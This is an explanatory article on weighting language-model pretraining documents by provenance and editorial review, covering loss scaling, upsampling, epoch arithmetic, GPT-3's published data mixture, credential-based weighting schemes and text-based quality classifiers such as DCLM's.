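# Weighting pretraining documents by provenance and editorial review

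## How a training corpus gives some documents more weight than others

Source weighting means making some documents count more than others when training a language model, based on where they come from. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a pretraining corpus, the text on which they first learn to predict what comes next. This corpus often contains trillions of words. Most of it comes from the open web, where anyone can publish and usually nobody checks the text. A much smaller part has gone through editorial review, meaning any check by someone other than the author, before or after publication. Examples include peer review at journals, newsroom editing, and volunteers' review of changes to Wikipedia.

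A document's provenance is its origin, including its site, author, publisher and date. Developers have to decide whether provenance should affect how much a document shapes the model. Ordinary training already gives some documents more weight than others, so a developer who never considers the question accepts that weighting by default.

### What ordinary training counts

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and puts a probability on every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares that forecast with the token that does come next, then nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that the true token would have had a higher probability. The penalty for document i is its loss:

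ℓᵢ = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave it after the earlier tokens. A probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum; a probability near 0 adds a lot. Training pushes down the average over the whole corpus, which has M tokens:

L = (1/M) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

That formula has no term for a document's author or publisher. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with web pages about Tim Cook of Apple. Some are biographies that give his job, and others are memes with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Every token in both carries the same factor, 1/M. The model can still learn to tell memes from biographies because they read differently, but the objective doesn't favour the biography as a source of facts.

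A corpus that takes web text as it comes weights sources by volume, so a model trained on it learns mostly from whoever publishes most. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to sort the documents in more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most pretraining corpora derive. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, and finance, law and science were among the scarcest subjects.

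### Four ways to treat documents unequally

The bluntest way is to drop documents. Each one gets a count nᵢ, and the model trains on

L = (1/M) Σᵢ nᵢ ℓᵢ, with nᵢ = 0 or 1

where M now covers only the tokens that remain. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, break such methods into a utility function, which gives the document a score, and a selection mechanism, which turns the score into a count. The score can be crude (does the document have more than ten tokens?) or it can estimate how likely the document is to be a Wikipedia article. Many developers take it from a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document from its text.

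Upsampling uses the same formula but lets the count go above 1:

L = (1/M) Σᵢ nᵢ ℓᵢ, with nᵢ = 0, 1, 2, 3 …

A document with nᵢ = 3 appears three times during training. Albalak and colleagues observe that developers who repeat documents very often set one value of nᵢ for an entire source, so that all books get one value and all web text another. Upsampling is therefore a natural tool for weighting by provenance, because it doesn't require judging individual documents.

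Scaling the loss leaves the counts alone and multiplies each document's penalty by a coefficient:

L = (1/M) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0

Training can multiply each document's loss by a coefficient wᵢ. With wᵢ = 3, a document that appears once contributes three times as much to the gradient as it would with wᵢ = 1. The coefficient can be set by any method. *ANML* (2026), a framework for training on data from many contributors, bases it on whether someone has verified the contribution, the contribution's age and the contributor's track record.

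Labelling gives no document extra weight. The developer puts a fact about the source, mᵢ, in front of the text, and the model learns to predict the text given that fact:

ℓᵢ = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | mᵢ, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Gao and colleagues call this metadata conditioning. In their version, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" precedes the document, and the loss is summed over only the document's own tokens.

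On paper, dropping and upsampling are both special cases of loss scaling. Dropping is a coefficient of 0, and upsampling looks like a coefficient of 2 or 3 for a whole source; *DataFlex* (2026) credits a formal version of this point to Zhao and colleagues. In a real training run the equivalence breaks down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, write out a single training step under each method. Let aₖ be source k's share of the batch of text in that step, gₖ the average direction in which its text pushes the parameters, and η the step size. Upsampling changes the shares from aₖ to aₖ′, while loss scaling keeps them and adds a coefficient:

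upsampling: step = −η Σₖ aₖ′ gₖ

loss scaling: step = −η Σₖ aₖ wₖ gₖ

Changing each source's sampling share from aₖ to aₖ′ gives the same average training step as multiplying its loss by wₖ = aₖ′/aₖ. The noise differs because upsampling a source estimates its gradient gₖ from more samples, whereas loss scaling multiplies an estimate from the original, smaller number. Within a fixed training budget, upsampling one source also leaves less room for the others, while loss scaling leaves the mix of documents unchanged.

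The same researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the loss on the mathematics, with the data unchanged, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. The experiment compares subjects rather than reviewed and unreviewed text, but it suggests that developers can adjust how strongly a text influences training separately from how often it appears, and that changing only the mixture changes both.

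### From a source's weight to the number of passes

Developers who publish their mixtures usually give a percentage for each source. Readers need a simple calculation to work out what that percentage means for a single document.

Let D be the number of tokens in the whole training run. Source k gets a weight aₖ, the share of those tokens that come from it, and the weights over all sources add up to 1. The run then draws aₖ × D tokens from the source. If the source holds only Uₖ tokens, the run goes through it eₖ times, where

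eₖ = aₖ × D ÷ Uₖ

One full pass over a set of documents is an epoch, so eₖ is the source's number of epochs.

A developer might train a model on 1,000 billion tokens drawn from a reviewed set of 10 billion tokens and a web set of 2,000 billion. If the reviewed set is given 5% of the training tokens, it supplies 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 billion, so the model sees each reviewed document 50 ÷ 10 = 5 times. The web set supplies the other 950 billion, which is 950 ÷ 2,000 = 0.475 of a pass, so more than half of the web documents never appear. Without weighting, the reviewed set would supply 10 ÷ 2,010, or about 0.5%, of the training tokens, and any document in either set would have a roughly even chance of appearing once. The 5% weighting therefore makes a reviewed document appear about ten times as often on average, and reduces the web set's contribution from 995 billion tokens to 950 billion.

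The number of passes depends on D. At the same 5% weight, a pilot on 100 billion tokens makes half a pass over the reviewed set, while a run on 10,000 billion makes fifty. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) raises this as a problem for mixture experiments, since a weight that looked good in the pilot may have quite a different effect in the full run.

Repeated text eventually becomes less useful than fresh text. The usual rule of thumb, from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), is that up to about four passes over the same data help nearly as much as new data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value falls with further passes, reaching one half after four or five passes when the run has up to 20 tokens per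 parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

Those figures come from repeating a whole corpus. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the worked example by repeating a small specialist set one to seven times and filling the rest of a fixed budget with web text that never repeated. For mathematics, the loss on unseen text of the same kind was lowest at around five passes. For Wikipedia, code and medical text, the best number of passes was lower. By this measure, five passes over a reviewed set is at the high end of reasonable, though a low loss on encyclopedia text does not mean that a model gets facts right. Developers do use about that many passes in practice. The first training stage in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) made four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion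 tokens.

A source's share of the mixture can matter separately from the number of passes over it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when the share reached 40%. At a share of 20%, training until each biography had appeared about 200 times did not help. They attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever lowers the average loss most. The threshold falls as models grow, so these percentages don't apply to large models, but real shares are also far lower. They report that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

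### GPT-3's mixture

GPT-3 is the standard historical example because OpenAI published its whole training mixture in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens.

| Source | Share of the run | Tokens in source | Passes by the formula | Passes OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 3.5 | 2.9 |
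| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Wikipedia holds 0.6% of the tokens on this list but made up 3% of the text used in training. A Wikipedia article appeared nearly eight times as often as a page from the filtered crawl. OpenAI's researchers said they sampled more often from the datasets they themselves judged to be higher-quality, and accepted a little overfitting (fitting the repeated text too closely) in exchange. Six years later, Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, still finds no agreed definition of "quality".

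The formula matches or nearly matches OpenAI's own count of passes for the crawl and the two book sets, but is further off for Wikipedia and WebText2. For Wikipedia, it gives 0.03 × 300 ÷ 3 = 3.0 passes, compared with OpenAI's 3.4, and rounding can explain the difference. Rounding cannot explain the difference for WebText2, where the formula gives 3.5 passes and OpenAI reports 2.9. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), also from OpenAI, reports 22.9 billion tokens in WebText2, and using that figure in the formula gives 2.9 passes.

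*Scaling Laws* also describes WebText2 as pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, where the link earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes from readers. GPT-3's two most repeated sources, Wikipedia and WebText2, were therefore included because of quite different signals. Volunteers edit Wikipedia for accuracy, among other things, whereas a vote on Reddit may only mean that somebody found a link funny.

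Developers continued to repeat Wikipedia in training after GPT-3. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) lists it as 4.5% of a 1.4-trillion-token training run, or 2.45 passes, while most of the other text appears once. When Parmar and colleagues compared weighting methods, the most common one for English text was still to set weights by hand, based on intuitions about quality. In their test, this method averaged 65.85 on a group of benchmarks, while spreading the weight evenly over sources, with a cap of one pass each, averaged 67.14. This is some reason not to trust hand-set weights without testing them.

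### What a web crawl records about provenance

GPT-3's developers assigned a weight to each of five large datasets. Weighting individual web pages by provenance requires signals that remain in the crawled data, and some are mostly lost.

A document's site is easy to identify because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the web address is readily available in many corpora built from Common Crawl. Rating the sites is harder because there are so many. Common Crawl's notice *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* counts 36.8 million registered domains in one crawl. The date of the crawl is also easy to identify because Common Crawl issues its captures as dated releases.

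Bylines and publishers' names appear on the page in layouts that vary by site. Many sites also state them in Schema.org markup, a shared vocabulary of machine-readable labels, which a developer can collect before stripping the page down to its text. Google and the Schema.org community began releasing counts of these labels in June 2026 with *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026), the labels for author, publisher and publication date each appear on more than 10 million domains. But a domain counts even if only one of its pages carries the label, and much of the markup comes from WordPress software rather than a publisher's deliberate choice.

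Declared facts can also be false. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues found this with copyright licences while assembling a corpus from 30 known sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). Their search of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers returned many pages that did not qualify, such as pages where the licence covered only an image, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. Bylines and claims of review can be wrong in the same way.

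The type of review a document has had is the most important signal for this kind of weighting, but it is also the one a crawl records worst. Schema.org has a label, *reviewedBy*, for people or organisations that have checked a page for accuracy or completeness. Between 10,000 and 100,000 domains used it in July 2026. PPC Land puts ClaimReview, the label for fact-checks, at 1,000 to 10,000 domains, and CorrectionComment, the label for corrections, at fewer than 1,000. In practice, a developer has to infer review from the collection a document belongs to. The Common Pile, for example, draws on the Directory of Open Access Books, an index of more than 94,000 peer-reviewed books. This inference is coarse, because a journal's site also carries editorials and letters that no referee reviewed.

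The publication date of a web page can sometimes be recovered. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) describes extracting it from the web address, where many news sites put the day, or from the page's code. Web servers can also send a Last-Modified date, but *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) found one on only about 17% of responses, and the last change to a page may come years after its publication. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of the widely used web corpus C4, often could not determine when a text was written, so it used the date the Internet Archive first captured the page. The archive had only about 65% of the addresses, and it sometimes first captured a page many months after publication. The crawl date at least gives the latest date on which the captured text could have been written.

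### Four positions on source weighting

People who build or study training corpora take four positions on what to do with these signals. Some would give reviewed and attributed sources more weight because outside checks catch errors. Others would judge the text alone, since both obscure and famous sites publish good and bad writing. A third group would label each document with its source and let the model learn what each source is good for. A fourth group objects to any ranking of authors by standing. They call it credentialism, which means treating an author's formal standing as a measure of the worth or truth of what they write, and they worry about whose writing it would push out. Some of these positions can be combined. For example, a developer can label every document and still train on Wikipedia more than once.

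## The case for giving reviewed and attributed sources more weight

Supporters of weighting start from the fact that some errors can't be detected from the text alone. A wrong drug dose can appear in the same units and the same kind of sentence as the right one. A referee can check the dose against the trial data, an editor can phone the author, and a journal can print a correction years later. A model in training can do none of this, so supporters want to give more weight to text that people have checked. Reviewers miss some errors, but the argument holds as long as reviewed text contains fewer of them than other text.

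Named authors also have more to lose from publishing errors. A pharmacologist who publishes a wrong dose under her own name may have to retract it, and colleagues will read her next paper more warily. The owner of an anonymous page risks very little and can start again at another web address.

The number of pages that repeat a claim is a poor substitute for editorial review or attribution. Anyone can copy a page for almost nothing, so that number depends largely on how entertaining or profitable the claim is. Ordinary training counts every copy that deduplication misses. *ANML*, a framework for weighting data from many contributors, objects that a Nobel laureate's contribution gets the same weight as an unverified submission.

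### Forty false pages against five reviewed ones

Suppose 40 unreviewed pages give the wrong year for a treaty and 5 reviewed pages give the right one. For the reviewed pages to outweigh the others, each must count for more than 40 ÷ 5 = 8 unreviewed pages.

The training loss leads to the same number if all 45 pages use the same words up to the year. Let p be the probability the model puts on the wrong year, 1 − p the probability it puts on the right one, and w the weight of a reviewed page. The loss on that one word, added up over the pages, is

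−40 log p − 5w log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when

p = 40 ÷ (40 + 5w)

Without extra weight, the model converges to a probability of 0.89 for the wrong year. At a weight of 8, both years have a probability of 0.5, and at higher weights the correct year is more likely.

GPT-3's mixture came close to this. OpenAI lists 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 0.44 over the filtered crawl. At those rates, five Wikipedia articles would have appeared 17 times in all and 40 crawled pages 17.6 times, so the wrong year would still have appeared slightly more often.

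However, every claim in a source gets the same weight, but the ratio of false pages to true ones varies from claim to claim. If 400 pages had the wrong year, the reviewed pages would need a weight above 80. The developer doesn't know these ratios in advance, and a weight large enough to outweigh the most popular myths would also magnify every mistake that reviewers missed.

Real models don't simply count pages, either. The text leading up to the year will differ across the 45 pages. If the wrong year appears mostly in forum posts and the right one in encyclopaedia articles, the model can learn both, and the wording of a question then affects which one it gives. The reviewed pages may also repeat the wrong year to correct it, so extra weight on them strengthens some of the wrong text too. A treaty year is also harder to learn if it contradicts thousands of pages that give the date the war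 ended. And a small model may not store a rare fact at all, as Gu and colleagues found with their invented biographies. The figure of 8 is best read as a measure of how lopsided the evidence is, not as a prediction of the weight at which a particular model would change its answer.

### ANML: turning verification and reputation into a weight

The developers of *ANML* wrote the argument down as a formula. Contribution i gets the weight

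wᵢ = qᵢ × vᵢ × rᵢ × Tᵢ

where each factor lies between 0 and 1.

The first factor, q, comes from the data. For each example, the software takes the gradient, which is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters, and adds up the squared distances between that gradient and those of its nearest neighbours. It then rescales the totals so that the example closest to its neighbours scores 1 and the most isolated scores 0. Krum, a 2017 technique for limiting the damage from corrupted contributions, uses the same scoring method.

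The next two factors come from outside the data. Verification, v, reflects whether anyone has checked the contribution itself, while reputation, r, reflects the contributor's record. The developers propose these values:

| Factor | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Independently reproduced | 0.90–0.95 |
| Verification | Peer-reviewed | 0.80–0.90 |
| Verification | From a known laboratory | 0.60–0.70 |
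| Verification | Vouched for only by the contributor | 0.20–0.30 |
| Verification | Flagged or retracted | 0.05–0.10 |
| Reputation | Top contributor in the field | 0.90–0.95 |
| Reputation | Good track record | 0.70–0.90 |
| Reputation | New contributor | 0.30–0.50 |
| Reputation | History of poor contributions | 0.10–0.30 |

The last factor lowers the weight with age:

T = e^(−δ × age)

The decay rate δ depends on the field. The proposed rates halve the weight of a mathematical result after about 700 years, machine-learning research after about 7 years, and breaking news after about 1.4 years.

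At the midpoint of each range, the two outside factors give a peer-reviewed contribution from someone with a good record a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and an unverified one from a newcomer a weight of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The ratio is 6.8, so even these seemingly generous weights would not quite let the reviewed contribution outweigh the 40 pages.

When the scores are multiplied, one bad signal can ruin the whole weight. In a test on a small set of wine measurements, the developers varied how closely verification and reputation tracked the true quality of the data. When both signals were pure noise, the product's error was 85% higher than Krum's. The two errors were equal at a correlation of about 0.5, and the product's was 40% lower at 0.7. The developers therefore recommend a blend, which turns the gradient scores and the outside scores into two sets of shares and averages them. The blend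 is safer, but it separates examples much less. Because all the scores lie between 0 and 1, one example can get at most about 2.7 times the weight of another before the age factor applies.

A third version adds a gate that discards the outside scores if their correlation with the gradient scores is 0.3 or less.

The experiments used five standard datasets of 178 to 32,561 examples and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The researchers gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, ranked all the examples by weight, and trained on the top 70%. So they tested the weights as a rule for dropping data, and no example counted more than once.

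On the wine data, training on everything gave an error of 26.0%. Krum alone reduced it to 12.4%, and multiplying the gradient, verification and reputation scores reduced it to 4.6%. Adding the age factor raised it to 5.5%, because the dataset has no meaningful dates. On the census records, the largest dataset, the combined score gave an error of 17.3%, compared with 17.7% for Krum and 18.9% for no weighting. When the data contained no bad examples, selection gave an error of 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for training on everything.

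The best experimental support for using provenance at all is probably one of the tests, which dealt with errors that are hard to detect. The researchers split images of handwritten digits among ten simulated contributors, 40% of them malicious, and made the wrong labels progressively harder to spot. With obvious errors, judging whole contributors improved results 1.3 times as much as judging images one by one. With the subtlest errors, it improved them 5.3 times as much. A developer can learn very little from a single plausible mistake but can find a pattern in a hundred contributions from the same person.

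None of the experiments trained a language model, and it is doubtful how far the results carry over to one. The researchers also drew verification and reputation scores at random instead of collecting real credentials, using higher ranges for good contributors than for most bad ones. This assumes what a supporter of weighting has to establish, that credentials track quality well enough to clear the break-even point. When the researchers simulated attackers with faked credentials, the blend's error rose to 20.5%, against 9.3% for Krum, and only the gated version fell back to Krum's level.

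### Hand-set weights in a retrieval system

Source weights are easier to try out after training, when a system looks up documents to answer a question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built such a system for health questions. An ordinary system ranks documents by how closely they match the question. Theirs multiplies the match by a weight λ for the type of source:

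score = similarity × λ

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assign 0.95 to peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 to government documents, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to reports from organisations, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to user posts, 0.35 to sources of unknown type and 0.30 to AI-generated text. They call these numbers "domain-informed assumptions". They did not learn the numbers from data and don't claim these are the best values.

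The researchers ran ten questions against a test collection of 120 documents. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if its topic matched, whatever its source, so the rise doesn't measure whether the answers became more accurate. A closer test of accuracy used ten planted documents with false or misleading medical claims. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, although all ten had low weights, and it rose on two of the questions. Planted documents falsely given respectable labels were even harder to move down the ranking.

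The results depended heavily on how far apart the weights were. On four of the questions, the weights above raised the share of relevant documents by 0.30. When the researchers narrowed the range of the weights to 0.25, the gain shrank to 0.05. An operator who dislikes the results can change such weights in minutes, but a developer who has trained a model with the wrong document weights must retrain at least part of it.

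### Deriving the weights from a trusted sample

Weights don't have to be guesses. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, start with a small reference set that the developer trusts and calculate how much weight every other source should get. They define the discrepancy dᵢ of source i as the largest gap that any model in the class under consideration can show between its average loss on that source and its average loss on the reference set:

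dᵢ = max over models h of | lossᵢ(h) − loss_ref(h) |

If some model does well on the source and badly on the reference set, the discrepancy is large. Let αᵢ be the share of the total weight that goes to source i, and mᵢ the number of examples it holds. The method picks the shares, which have to add up to 1, that minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ + λ √( Σᵢ αᵢ² ÷ mᵢ )

The first part is small when the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The second part is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its size. The number λ sets the balance between them. As λ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set, and as it grows very large, the method weights every example equally.

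Both parts come from a theorem that bounds how much worse the trained model can do on the target task than the best model available. The second part accounts for variance. A model trained on few examples depends heavily on which examples it happened to get, and putting most of the weight on a small source has much the same effect as shrinking the dataset.

Suppose a reviewed source has 10,000 documents and the web has 990,000. If all documents count equally, the square root is 0.001. If all the weight goes to the reviewed source, it is 0.01, ten times as large. But if each reviewed document gets a weight of 8, the tipping point in the treaty example, the reviewed source has only about 7.5% of the total weight and the square root is 0.0012. This raises variance as much as cutting the collection from a million documents to about 700,000 would. Moderate weighting therefore raises variance fairly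 little, and the increase becomes severe only when a developer trains on little besides the reviewed text.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on product reviews and animal pictures. The Morning Paper's *Robust learning from untrusted sources*, a blog summary of the work, reports that they corrupted some of the picture sources by shuffling labels, blurring images or adding dead pixels. The method did better than training on the reference set alone or on all the data pooled together, particularly when many of the sources were bad.

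The theory offers weaker support for favoring reviewed sources than it first seems to. Trust here means resemblance to a reference set, regardless of peer review. If the reference set consists of everyday questions and answers, journal articles could have a large discrepancy from it and lose weight, however accurate they are. To give reviewed text more weight, a developer has to put reviewed text into the reference set, which assumes that it deserves more weight. The theorem also requires a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss for language models grows without bound as the probability of the true word approaches zero.

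### What current training recipes repeat

Several developers now publish enough detail to show whether they favour reviewed text. Most favour it to some extent, though they seldom give review as the reason.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list the number of passes for the sources of Soofi S, a model that trained on about 27 trillion tokens. They describe any count above one as deliberate upsampling of a "high-value source". Academic and wiki text made up 8.0% of the mixture in the long first phase and 6.4% in the second. The first phase also included a licensed archive of 916 German newspapers and trade publications, at 1.3%. A synthetic collection that contains Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopaedic material got five passes. German web pages got more, 8.4 passes, and they qualified by scoring in the top tenth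 for educational quality on an automatic test of the text. (The run used only about 20 of the 23 trillion tokens in the first-phase pool, so the real number of passes was roughly an eighth lower.)

Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the larger sources in the Common Pile and gave more weight to sources whose models did well. They assumed that the smaller sources were high-quality and repeated each of them six times over a run of a trillion tokens. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on their mixture scored higher than one trained on filtered web text on MMLU and ARC, two tests of mostly academic knowledge, but lower on everyday common sense. They suggest that the corpus contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, most of which no editor has seen.

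*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, describes a recipe that does the opposite of what the argument for review recommends. Its developers repeat a web document according to how many copies of it the crawl contained. Documents with 2 to 5 copies get a weight of 3, and the weight rises in steps to 10 for those with more than 1,000. A paper or an encyclopaedia article from outside the crawl gets at most 2. Scientific papers make up about 4.4% of the mixture and Wikipedia about 1.8%. The developers acknowledge that copying is only an indirect sign of quality. If the 40 false pages about the treaty were copies of one text, and the 5 reviewed pages copies of one paper, the false text would still outweigh the paper, but by 5 to 2 rather than 40 to 5, because the weights rise more slowly than the number of copies.

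*Olmo 3* (2025) first sets the shares of different topics, then repeats the better-scoring documents within a source. In its trials with small models, this method worked better than only filtering out the worst text, and it doesn't depend on who published a document.

The reasons given in these reports are value, small size, copying and measured performance. Accuracy may not be the main attraction even for scientific text, whose popularity as training data *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) attributes to its effect on reasoning. The paper also gives a practical reason to collect reviewed text separately, which is that web crawls can miss it. Fewer than 2% of pages overlapped between its openly licensed collection and the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular web corpus. Crawlers often pick up the web page with a paper's abstract but miss the PDF of the full paper.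 The best-maintained sites are also overrepresented among those that have begun to restrict crawling. A developer who relies on a web crawl will therefore start with less reviewed text than exists, even before applying any weights.

### How far a small reviewed set can stretch

An obvious objection is that there isn't enough reviewed text. GPT-3's developers could give Wikipedia 3% of the training run because the run was short. If Wikipedia still held the 3 billion tokens they counted, filling 3% of a 27-trillion-token run would take 270 passes through it. Five passes, about the most that research on repetition supports, would fill less than 0.06% of the run.

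*Repetition Mismatch* tests how many times text that people have reviewed can usefully be repeated in training. The researchers mixed ordinary web pages with 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's "Good" and "Featured" articles, which volunteer editors have assessed against published standards, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on unseen articles of the same kind. In runs of 3.7 billion tokens, their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, did best with 15% Wikipedia, or about five passes through the articles. A model with 30 million parameters did best with about 24 passes. Larger models seem to need fewer passes to learn what they can from a text, so the limit may be lower still for commercial models.

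When the researchers trained the largest model on a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture contained no web text, because training on Wikipedia alone took only two passes over it. A developer who used that mixture for the full run would have trained on the same articles 32 times. The researchers propose shrinking the reviewed set in proportion to the trial run, so that the number of passes stays the same.

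The researchers also tried two reviewed sources together, and the result partly answers the objection. For a model of 757 million parameters, the best share of reviewed text was 15% with Wikipedia alone and 20% with abstracts of biomedical papers alone. With both, the best mixture had 17.5% of each, or 35% in total. The limit applies to each source separately, so a developer who wants more reviewed text does better to add another source than to repeat the first. The researchers judged these mixtures only by loss on the reviewed text itself, which favours including a lot of it.

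Repeating sources past the limit wastes training more than it harms the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on two trillion tokens by making about two passes over their one-trillion-token mixture, which meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. The model was still competitive with others of the same size and training budget, including Meta's Llama 2, though the team expects a mixture designed for the longer run to do better.

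Five passes over the reviewed pages can give them a weight of 8 only if the run covers no more than five-eighths of the web text. If it covers all the web text once, the reviewed pages need eight passes, and the later ones add less than the first. Developers could avoid the extra passes by scaling the loss or by having a model restate the reviewed text in new words. Droste and colleagues used the German part of SYNTH, a collection in which software expanded 58,698 articles from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks into more than 41 billion words, or about 700,000 words per article. Human editors checked the original articles, but nobody could have checked the expansions in the same way, so a developer who gives them an encyclopaedia's weight is trusting the model that wrote them.

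## The case for judging the text and not its source

People who would judge the text alone argue that a model learns only from the tokens it reads, so whatever makes a document worth reading, including an editor's improvements, should be visible in the text, whoever wrote it. A retired machinist on a hobby forum may explain how to cut a screw thread better than any engineering department's website does. Weighting by source would give that post the same low weight as the forum's chatter, and would give a university's parking rules the same high weight as its lecture notes.

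Scoring the text is also practical because every document has text, so a developer doesn't need to rate millions of domains or guess how each one checks its content.

A wrong drug dose can read exactly like a right one. This is the weak point of judging only the text, and supporters of source weighting start from it. How much it matters depends on what text scores detect in practice.

### How a quality classifier works

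To build a classifier, the developer begins with a positive set of documents, which contains the kind of text the developer wants more of, and a negative set, which is usually a random sample of the crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used about 400,000 documents, half of them positive, to build the classifier behind DCLM, a widely used web corpus. The negative documents only had to be typical of the crawl, so nobody had to establish that they were bad.

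Software then turns each document into a list of numbers, x. The tool that worked best for DCLM, fastText, uses the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the document. Other classifiers use an embedding model, a neural network that gives similar texts similar lists of a few hundred numbers. Training finds a set of weights w and a constant b such that the score

s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out near 1 for positive documents and near 0 for negative ones. Finally, the classifier scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps each document whose score exceeds a threshold τ.

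The score doesn't simply measure resemblance to the positive set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a document the score

s(x) = p₊(x) ÷ (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

where p₊ is how common such a document is in the positive set and p₋ is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose that step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the positive set and 0.5% of the crawl. They score 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. If short news items make up 10% of the positive set and 20% of the crawl, they score only 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33, although the positive set contains five times as many of them. High scores go to whatever sets the positive examples apart from ordinary web text.

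Provenance can still affect a quality classifier through the choice of positive examples. OpenAI filtered the crawl for GPT-3 using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. But a classifier with Wikipedia as its positive set gives high scores to pages on any site that read like Wikipedia, without giving extra weight to Wikipedia itself.

Text scores can carry over between languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) used a multilingual embedding model to train a classifier on English examples only. They then used the classifier to filter French, German and Chinese web text, and models trained on the filtered text improved by 2–4%. A developer who weighted sources instead would have needed a separate list of trustworthy publishers for each language.

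### DCLM's positive examples

In DCLM, Li and colleagues draw the documents for every experiment from the same pool of web text and use a fixed training recipe for each model size, so that differences between models come from the choice of documents. Their main measure is the average score on 22 benchmarks, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to a perfect score.

They tried several positive sets with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each time keeping the top-scoring 10% of documents:

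| Positive examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a largely synthetic collection of instructions with answers. The researchers took high-scoring posts from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. So no editor or referee had approved any of the text in the winning set. The Wikipedia classifier may even have hurt performance. RefinedWeb, a public web corpus cleaned only by simple rules, scored 36.9 at the same scale, though its makers extracted the text with different software.

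Loosening the best classifier's threshold to the top 15% lowered the average to 39.8, and loosening it to the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the filtered corpus's success. When the researchers removed passages that matched questions from two of the benchmarks, the scores on both rose slightly. A more likely explanation is that the positive examples resemble the tests. Both OpenHermes and ELI5 consist of questions or requests followed by clear answers, and most benchmarks require the same kind of response.

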